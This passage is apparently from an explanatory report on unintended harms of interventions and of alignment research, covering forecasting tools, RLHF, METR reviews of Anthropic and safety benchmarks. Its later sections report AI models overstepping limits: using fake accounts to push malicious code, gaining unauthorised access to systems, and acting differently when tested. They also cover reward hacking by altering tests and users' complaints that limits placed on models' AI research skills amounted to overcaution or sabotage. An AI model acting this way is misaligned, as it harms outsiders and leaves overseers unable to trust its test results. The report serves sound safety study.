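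Two newer tools are meant for use during planning. Stratil and colleagues built the CONSEQUENT framework from 18 theoretical papers and 15 systematic reviews. It lists eight domains, with 23 subdivisions, in which a public health measure might have unintended effects, and eight mechanisms that might produce them. Users first draw a diagram of how the measure should work, then go through both lists to look for other effects. They then identify who might be affected, read about similar measures, and consult the people concerned, including opponents. The mechanisms include people resisting a measure and people turning to substitutes, so the framework covers two of the five features.

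Stratil and colleagues tested the CONSEQUENT framework by checking whether it had a place for the effects reported in four reviews of unintended effects, on drug prevention, Covid-19 measures in schools, travel restrictions and sugary drinks. Team members had conducted or helped with all four reviews. This tests whether the framework's list is complete, but a complete list may still fail to distinguish harmful measures from harmless ones. Stratil and colleagues ask for further testing on more varied measures. *Harms and Negative or Unintended Consequences of Social Prescribing*, a later review of schemes that refer patients to community activities and support, also used CONSEQUENT to sort harms that others had already reported.

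The other tool, IN CASE, comes from Government Communications, the British government's communications service. Its letters stand for six prompts: intended behaviour, non-target audiences, compensatory behaviours, additional behaviours, signalling and emotional impact. One of its hypothetical examples is a case of worse replacement, in which random drug tests at work lead employees to switch to more dangerous drugs that the tests can't easily detect.

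The IN CASE guide works through the example of a £1 voucher for every £10 that shoppers spend on fresh fruit and vegetables, and lists 15 possible side effects, from empty shelves to people buying sweets with the voucher. If a fruit voucher raises 15 concerns, almost any policy will raise many, so planners can't use the length of the list to decide which policies to stop. The guide tells users to rank each concern by likelihood and severity, but it gives no method for estimating either. It reports no trial of the tool on real campaigns and invites users to write in about their experience.

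An older idea, the "dark" logic model, has come closer to a real test. It sets out, step by step, how a programme could do harm, as an ordinary logic model does for the good it should do. Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues (2024), in *Recording harms in randomized controlled trials of behavior change interventions*, reviewed 37 articles and found only one, on dark logic, that described a method for identifying plausible harms. They also cite a check of 151 trial protocols, which found that 52 percent did not define non-serious harm and another 25 percent used a definition from drug trials, which would miss a harm such as stigma.

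*Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a trial of local "alcohol health champions", set out a dark logic model of the harms it might cause before it began. For each possible harm, the researchers considered how agencies might interact in unintended ways, what had happened in similar programmes, or what people with local knowledge expected. They intended to test each prediction against the evidence. A trial like this can test its own predictions, but it would take many such trials to establish how often such predictions are right.

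Nobody seems to have tested any of these tools by scoring a large number of interventions in advance and then checking which ones backfired. Such a study would be expensive, because at a base rate of 3.4 percent, researchers would have to follow about 590 programmes to observe 20 harmful ones. Host-range testing of insects does have a track record on new cases, but it addresses a much narrower question than whether a policy will do harm.

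### Can people or AI models forecast the sign?

Planners could also ask people what they expect to happen, instead of using the lists. In one direct test, more than 100 people read short descriptions of ten social programmes and guessed whether each had a positive effect, a negative effect or none, according to WestEd, a research organisation that had worked on two of the programmes. One of the ten was Scared Straight. The average score was 4 out of 10, according to MacAskill's *Can you guess which government programs will work?*. Random guessing would score 3.3 on average. MacAskill helped create the quiz, and quiz makers have a reason to choose programmes with surprising results, so people may do somewhat better with ordinary ones.

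Economists can get the direction wrong too. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave strangers "lost" wallets and counted how many returned them. Economists predicted that 69 percent would return an empty wallet and 66 percent one containing $94, so they expected the money to make people slightly less honest. Instead, the money raised the return rate from 39 to 66 percent.

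Evans, Imai and Toussaert also gathered 104 papers with forecasts by more than 41,000 people, and checked how often the forecasts picked the better of two policies. Some ways of combining the forecasts beat random guessing. Picking the better policy is similar to predicting whether a policy will do net harm, but the better of two policies may still be worse than doing nothing.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 forecasts from a website that collects predictions before researchers publish their results. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effect fairly well, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. This could hide a backfire, since someone who always overestimates by 0.1 will forecast +0.05 for a programme whose true effect is −0.05. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy,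 and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. A programme's designers tend to be both expert and confident, so they may not be the best people to ask whether it will do harm.

AI models have recently become good at the same task. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 percent accuracy on the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Because those experiments were already in the literature, some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

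Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, largely avoided that problem by using only results that appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. The models were given the researchers' plans and forecast 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of these. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome normally varies between people). The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80 percent ranges contained the true result between 75 and 83 percent of the time.

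These forecasts are good, but they provide little evidence about whether forecasters can predict backfires, because few of the results or forecasts were negative. At a base rate of harm of 3.4 percent, a forecaster who always predicts "no harm" is right 96.6 percent of the time without identifying a single harmful programme. Small effects also make harm hard to predict, since a forecast of +0.04 with a typical error of 0.05 is compatible with a small harm.

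The models also forecast only outcomes that the researchers had planned to measure. A similar exercise on Bangladesh's wells in the 1970s would have asked about diarrhoea, and even a perfect forecaster would have predicted a benefit and missed the harm. Vivalt notes that a few papers account for much of the total error. If harmful programmes are among them, the forecasts are least accurate where accuracy matters most.

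The ranges may be more useful than the central forecasts. Vivalt found that forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a planner could use the ranges to decide which programmes to try on a small scale first.

A better test of whether forecasters can predict the direction of an effect would include many harmful cases and score them separately. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) offers a possible format. It gives AI models and 12 people information from before five policy changes on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and asks whether activity will rise, fall or stay within 20 percent of the estimated level without the change. The 40 correct answers are 16 rises, 13 cases of little change and 11 falls, so a forecaster can't score well by always giving the same answer. Researchers could do the same with social programmes, using better, unchanged and worse as the three answers.

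### Hindsight bias and forgotten warnings

People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have seen it coming. This hindsight bias can make a useless feature look like a good predictor. Suppose a feature is present in half of the interventions that backfire and half of those that don't. If assessors who know the outcomes look harder for it in the backfires, they might find it in 70 percent of those but only 35 percent of the rest. If 20 percent of all interventions backfire, those with the feature would then seem to backfire 33 percent of the time, when the true figure is still 20. Almost anyone today would say that heroin was an obvious replacement for OxyContin, but in 2010 regulators could point to Talwin as a similar change that seemed to have worked.

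One remedy is to write predictions down before the results arrive. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, complained that there was no systematic way to record what scientists believed before a study. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which hosted the 100 projects, now provides one. A user quoted on the website found that recorded forecasts help to answer people who see a disappointing result and say "we never thought that would work".

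For older cases, researchers could give assessors the planning documents and withhold the outcome. That wouldn't work for the cane toad, because the outcome is well known, but it might work for the hundreds of obscure programmes in a systematic review. For recent programmes, an AI model whose training data ended before the results came out could do the scoring, much as Vivalt's models made their forecasts.

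Hindsight also makes ignored critics look wiser than their record may justify. Walter Froggatt was right about the toad, and Lokuge and colleagues warned that closing wells could increase diarrhoea before there was evidence of more child deaths. To judge how well such warnings predict harm, we would need to know how often people ignored similar ones and the intervention went well. Suppose critics object to 90 percent of the interventions that backfire and 60 percent of those that don't. If 20 percent of all interventions backfire, a government that heeded every objection would cancel 660 interventions in 1,000, including 180 that would have backfired and 480 that would not.

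Nobody seems to have made such a count. Some warnings of harm have been misleading, such as the exaggerated predictions of perverse effects that Hirschman collected, or the laboratory tests that made South Africa's nightshade beetles look like a threat to aubergines. If Froggatt had opposed every introduction, his objection to the toad would not have been evidence about the toad in particular.

Specific warnings are more useful, because planners can check them regardless of the critic's track record. The Rockhampton newspaper, for example, pointed out that Queensland's beetles spent two weeks in the trees, out of a toad's reach. The Bureau could have tested this by putting toads and greyback beetles in an enclosure with a few trees and counting how many beetles survived to lay eggs.

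## Alignment research that speeds up AI development

Some critics of alignment research warn that it brings powerful AI closer before anyone knows how to control it. This claim is specific enough to check, and whether it is true depends partly on which kind of research they mean.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the broadest recent statement of priorities, drawing on more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries. It divides AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Its urgent priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check oversight that companies have handed over to other AI systems. These priorities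 reflect what the experts want, not how funders and companies divide their money, for which there seem to be no reliable public figures.

Alignment research is narrower than AI safety. A typical alignment portfolio contains five kinds of work, and each could plausibly speed up AI development.

| Kind of work | What researchers do | How it could speed up development |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Train models to follow instructions and behave well | Models become more useful and easier to sell |
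| Interpretability | Study what happens inside a model | Engineers learn how to improve it |
| Evaluations | Test what models can do and how they behave | Good results reassure customers, and developers train towards the tests |
| Theory | Work out how an AI system's goals could go wrong | An insight about learning helps to build stronger systems |
| Field-building | Recruit, train and fund new researchers | Some of them take jobs making models more capable |

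### Capability side effects

Safety work has a capability side effect when it also makes AI systems more powerful or useful, or gets them deployed sooner. The Singapore document openly presents one such effect as a benefit. Doubts about reliability and security are keeping organisations from adopting AI agents, so Casper and Mindermann call progress on these problems "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

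Safety work that makes a system more powerful is hazard creation in the strict sense, because powerful AI that people can't control is the danger that alignment research should guard against. Safety work that only makes a system more useful contributes indirectly, because customers pay more and the developer spends the money on a stronger system. Either effect can be an irreversible step, since nobody can withdraw a training method once other companies have read about it, or get back the time lost if powerful AI arrives sooner.

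A method that slightly speeds up AI development can still do net good. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of preparation before powerful AI arrives lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Losing a week of preparation then raises that chance by about 0.02 points (1 ÷ 52). A method that brings powerful AI forward by a week does net good if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than that in other ways. If a year of preparation lowered the chance by 10 points instead, the threshold would be about 0.2 points.

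### Training with human feedback

The longest argument about whether alignment research makes AI more capable as a side effect concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its first round of training, a language model can only predict how a text will continue. If someone asks it for a soup recipe, it may reply with three more requests for recipes, like those on a web forum. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people which of several answers from the model they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

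Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, who had been writing about the approach since 2015, joined OpenAI in 2017 and later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He expected the basic method to fail once AI systems did things that people could not judge, and he wanted to work on fixes. But few researchers cared about these deeper problems, because most thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that the basic method worked. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team that applied it to language models, and others at OpenAI later began using it in products.

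OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Christiano published his defence that same month. He gave several reasons to think that his work had done more good than harm:

- Researchers learn more from building a basic solution and watching it fail than from arguing about how it might fail.
- More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients.
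- Other companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, work nearly as well.
- Slower progress now would partly lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realised what AI could do.

He also guessed at the size of the harm. He thought his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, which brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

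If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues, then his team's work did less good as well as less harm. If another company would have developed it two years later, his team gets credit and blame for only those two years. When a commenter said this made his work neutral, Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way still matters. That is reasonable, but his defence then depends on what alignment researchers learned in the meantime, which nobody has measured.

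Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, made the most detailed criticism. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF. He also doubted that other companies would soon have done the same, because only Anthropic also had its own RLHF system, and many of the same people had founded it. Christiano thought that the chat format and free access mattered more, and that a version trained on examples of good conversations instead of RLHF would have had a similar effect.

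In their exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. His guess for the whole ChatGPT release was one to four weeks. Habryka replied that each of these dollars was probably three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the money would go directly towards building human-level systems. Multiplying one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. In the invented example, 10 weeks adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk.

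Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. An estimate in weeks can leave out this heavy left tail, because companies in a close race may also use their remaining time less carefully.

Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot, Sydney, in February 2023 seemed to support Habryka. The chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method could not produce a product people would pay for. If the guess was right, imitation was a worse substitute for RLHF than Christiano had claimed. But this is one product, which Microsoft may have released in a hurry, and the evidence about its training was indirect.

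RLHF probably brought powerful AI forward by a few days to a few months. Whether it did net harm depends mostly on how much it helped later alignment research, and on whether the companies it enriched behaved better than those that would otherwise have led the field. Christiano did not think all RLHF research was good. He wanted researchers to justify each project by the important failure it would help fix.

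### Companies founded over concern about AI risk

Concern about AI risk also contributed to the founding of three leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, regarded advanced AI as a leading danger to humanity, and two early investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, had given money to research on AI risk. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology alone. In 2021 former OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Amodei had been Christiano's manager and had persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of a simulation.

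The usual defence is that the same people would otherwise have worked at companies that cared less about safety. Suppose 500 researchers leave a company where 5 percent of staff work on safety and start one where 20 percent do. The number of them working on safety rises from 25 to 100, and the number making AI more capable falls from 475 to 400. But if rivals respond to the new competitor by hiring 200 more people to make AI more capable, the total number doing that work rises by 125, even though the founders shifted their effort towards safety.

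A new company also attracts money. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Some of that money would have gone to other AI companies if Anthropic had not existed, but nobody knows how much.

The best outside evidence of how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Their main measure, a combined score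 on many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, it accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.)

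These figures show that a company founded over safety concerns is speeding up AI development, at least its own. They don't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, or how much of the acceleration came from alignment research. They do affect how much harm a capability side effect does. If models improve twice as fast, a discovery that used to save two weeks now saves only one. But less time may be left before powerful AI arrives, so each remaining week could matter more.

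METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that reason is sound, publishing the full safety assessment would itself have helped other developers build more capable AI. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

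### The charge of safety branding

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement released on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. CAIS also charges that Anthropic describes self-improving AI as a danger but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

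More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Geoffrey Irving, who started the language model team at OpenAI. The signatories also include people who want AI built as fast as possible and some who run their own AI companies. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show wide agreement that Anthropic has sped up AI too much, since some signatories would approve of it speeding up AI.

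Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This addresses the charge of racing if the premise is true and Anthropic's presence doesn't make others race harder, but even then it doesn't address the charge that the company has weakened its own commitments.

Anthropic does try to limit one kind of speed-up. In late November, some users complained that its Claude models were sabotaging their machine learning research. As Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, a spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades answers about AI research when people use the models, but said it had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. One was writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. These limits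 could slow dangerous research elsewhere. But if Anthropic's staff use models without them, the limits would slow competitors without slowing Anthropic.

The criticism about branding matters for research portfolios because no technical review would find the side effect it describes. A study of a model's inner workings might not make any model more capable, yet still help the company that published it hire talented engineers. Measuring this effect would require finding out how many of those engineers would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

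### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

One way to look for technical side effects is to check whether safety scores rise as models become more capable. Researchers at CAIS and several universities did this in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score for each model. This score is the first principal component, the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

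| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, a task used to study oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises common moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Knows how likely it is to be right | 0.20 |
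| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was about 0.68, so the first four safety benchmarks followed general capability more closely than most capability tests followed each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured capability. A company could train a larger model and present its better scores on those benchmarks as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

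A high correlation doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, since it probably arises mostly because more capable models know more facts and so avoid more misconceptions. It is better evidence that some safety work is unnecessary because larger models will solve the problem anyway. Safety research has more to add on the problems with negative correlations, which got worse as models improved.

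How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy also depends on how calibration is measured. The Brier score, a common measure, combines how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy with the accuracy itself. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for the purer measure in the table. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model. That suggests testing for capability side effects more directly, by applying a safety method to one model and measuring its capability before and after.

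Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability or several other research areas that lacked established benchmarks. They also called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm", which goes well beyond what their correlations can show. Their figures come from models that are now more than two years old, and such correlations change over time. For example, they suspect that an older test of language understanding once measured something distinct and only later began to track general capability. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to current benchmarks. Some current benchmarks may also mislead because models can recognise when they are being tested.

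### Visible and hidden problems

Safety research could bring powerful AI forward without making any model more capable, simply by removing a reason to wait. The researcher Wei Dai set out this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025). "Legible" problems are ones that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, such as a chatbot that helps terrorists. "Illegible" ones are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument has four steps:

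1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
2. They may well deploy it while a hidden problem is unsolved, because they don't know about it or don't take it seriously.
3. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

Wei Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Suppose researchers will solve the last visible problem in 2030 and the last hidden one in 2032. Leaders who wait only for the visible problems to be solved will deploy AI two years too early. If extra funding gets the visible problems solved by 2028, they will deploy it four years too early.

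The candidates in Wei Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), include the concentration of power after human-level AI arrives, the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

The first step is the easiest to doubt. Several people in the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* pointed out that leaders already deploy systems with obvious problems. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will deploy in 2029 whatever happens, solving the visible problem in 2028 makes the system safer without bringing deployment forward.

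Wei Dai replied that the argument can be limited to problems that would delay deployment. That fixes the logic, but a funder then has to work out which problems those are. The Singapore document suggests that unreliable agents are one, although in that case customers are the ones waiting. CAIS's complaint that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause is evidence against such delays, because a company that won't wait for a solution can't deploy sooner when it gets one.

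Another commenter objected that problems are often easiest to solve once they are visible, because researchers can then study them in real systems, so avoiding them at that point would waste the best chance to fix them. Wei Dai acknowledges that Christiano's defence of RLHF leads to a similar objection, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can make progress on a hidden one. He would respond by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on.

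As with ignored warnings about older interventions, it is hard to tell an important hidden problem from one that people ignore for good reason. A funder who favours problems because leaders don't take them seriously will probably support some that don't deserve it.

Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, described a more practical way to choose research problems in a 2023 talk, which a commenter on Wei Dai's post quotes. He imagines a company about to deploy a very powerful system and trying to handle the alignment problems as well as it can, and asks what research done now would improve its plan. This favours problems that the company will eventually recognise but isn't yet working on. A solution is then ready when the company needs it, but it still brings deployment forward if the company would otherwise have waited for one. Developers could make it easier to judge whether they would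 wait by publishing a list of the unsolved problems that would lead them to postpone a release.

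## Alignment research that gives false reassurance or makes models worse

A developer that promises to hold a model back until researchers have solved certain problems needs tests that show whether those problems are solved. If the tests miss one, the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. This would be unmeasured harm, as with Bangladesh's tube wells, which counted as safe because their water was low in germs. A model can likewise pass its safety tests and still be dangerous in a way they don't cover.

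Models can score well on safety tests but behave worse elsewhere for fairly ordinary reasons. Many tests are short, artificial scenarios, whereas customers give models long tasks with access to real files and accounts. Safety training may improve behaviour only in situations that resemble the training examples. Recent models also often treat a task as a possible test, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside them.

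A test that misses problems can do good or harm, depending on what developers would have done without it. Suppose developers build 1,000 models, 100 of which would behave dangerously after release, and a test catches 20 of those 100 and flags none of the safe ones. If the developers would have released every model without the test, it prevents 20 dangerous releases. If they would have released none without a reassuring result, the test leads to 80 dangerous releases, along with 900 safe ones.

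Overconfidence in the test adds to the danger. Of the 980 models that pass, 80 are dangerous, or about 8 percent. A developer who wrongly believes the test catches 80 of the 100 dangerous models would expect 920 to pass and only 20 of those to be dangerous, or about 2 percent. If that developer accepts risks of up to 5 percent, it will release models that are too risky by its own standard.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

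Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In February the company had called it very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that testers have missed, that the misbehaviour it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that if something did go wrong, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

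Layers like these add a lot of protection if they fail independently. If two checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both, compared with 10 percent if both checks miss the same models. A model that behaves differently in tests could weaken several layers at once, because testers would underestimate both its abilities and its misalignment. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report.

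METR, a nonprofit, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

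The last of these doubts is the most serious. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees is right for every healthy patient, so a correct reading doesn't show that it works. Similarly, Anthropic can be right that the risk is low today even if its methods would give the same answer when the risk was high.

METR had agreed with Anthropic twice before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and in its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

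| Date of review | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because capabilities were limited |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but noted that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour |
| October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited |

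Limited capability is a sound reason for calling a model safe, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe is fairly harmless even if it is misaligned. But this reason stops applying as models improve, and Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. Anthropic will then need to rely on its tests and safeguards, the parts of the argument that METR trusted less.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing and METR's conclusions did not change. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report therefore had more reason for confidence than the facts supported.

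None of this shows that the risk report did net harm. METR found a weakness in the evidence before it led to a catastrophe, which is how outside review should work. Showing net harm would require evidence that Anthropic released a model or used it more freely because of unreliable tests, and that harm followed. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show whether the tests are good enough, because METR expected none from models of this ability anyway.

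A safeguard can also give false reassurance when nobody has switched it on. Anthropic uses filters called blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on traffic from contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The 133 million in its headline is the number of unprotected conversations, not the number of attempts to build weapons. Testing the filters would not have revealed the gap, because they may work perfectly wherever they run. Finding it required checking which conversations passed through them.

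### Safety tests that affected real people

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause the kind of harm they are meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so the model would have a real attacker's tools, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

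Anthropic found similar failures in evaluations built by an outside partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, so it may have thought its targets were not real. That would make its behaviour less alarming, but no less harmful to the systems' owners.

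The company's first search for such cases also gave false reassurance. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is encouraging, but four known cases are too few to estimate how many others the search may have missed.

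People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident they have found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter from Anthropic to Congress, which blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Closing the connection solves the problem if misconfiguration is the whole explanation. But if the model was also too willing to attack, this protects outsiders only during tests, and customers still get a model with the same tendency. Misconfiguration is an even weaker explanation for what happened at AISI, where the testers had switched on the internet themselves.

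Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. If better training caused the improvement, the models are less dangerous. But they may be as dangerous as before if they behaved well because they recognised the test, and the test has then become less useful. The score could improve by the same amount in either case.

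These incidents harmed people outside the laboratory, unlike a gap in a risk report. But they don't show that the testing did net harm, which also depends on what governments and companies learned from it and how they used what they learned. For example, a government that knows a model will attack strangers can act before thousands of customers have it.

The feedback was also much faster than in the older cases. In Bangladesh, fifteen years passed between the first diagnoses across the border and a national survey of the wells. AISI published its incident report on 4 August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. AISI could respond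 in weeks because its tests left records, somebody read them, and the people in charge could stop the tests. Anthropic's fourth incident also left a record, but nobody looked at it for seven months.

### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Training can also make a model worse in ways that its training score does not show. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass. The harm may spread beyond that task, because a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

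*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Anthropic researchers (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise under realistic training conditions. In that study, the misalignment grew out of reward hacking, and ordinary safety training removed only part of it. A developer who tested only where the model had improved would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

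One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that allows the shortcut. This doesn't stop the model from taking the shortcut, but it can keep bad behaviour from spreading to other situations.

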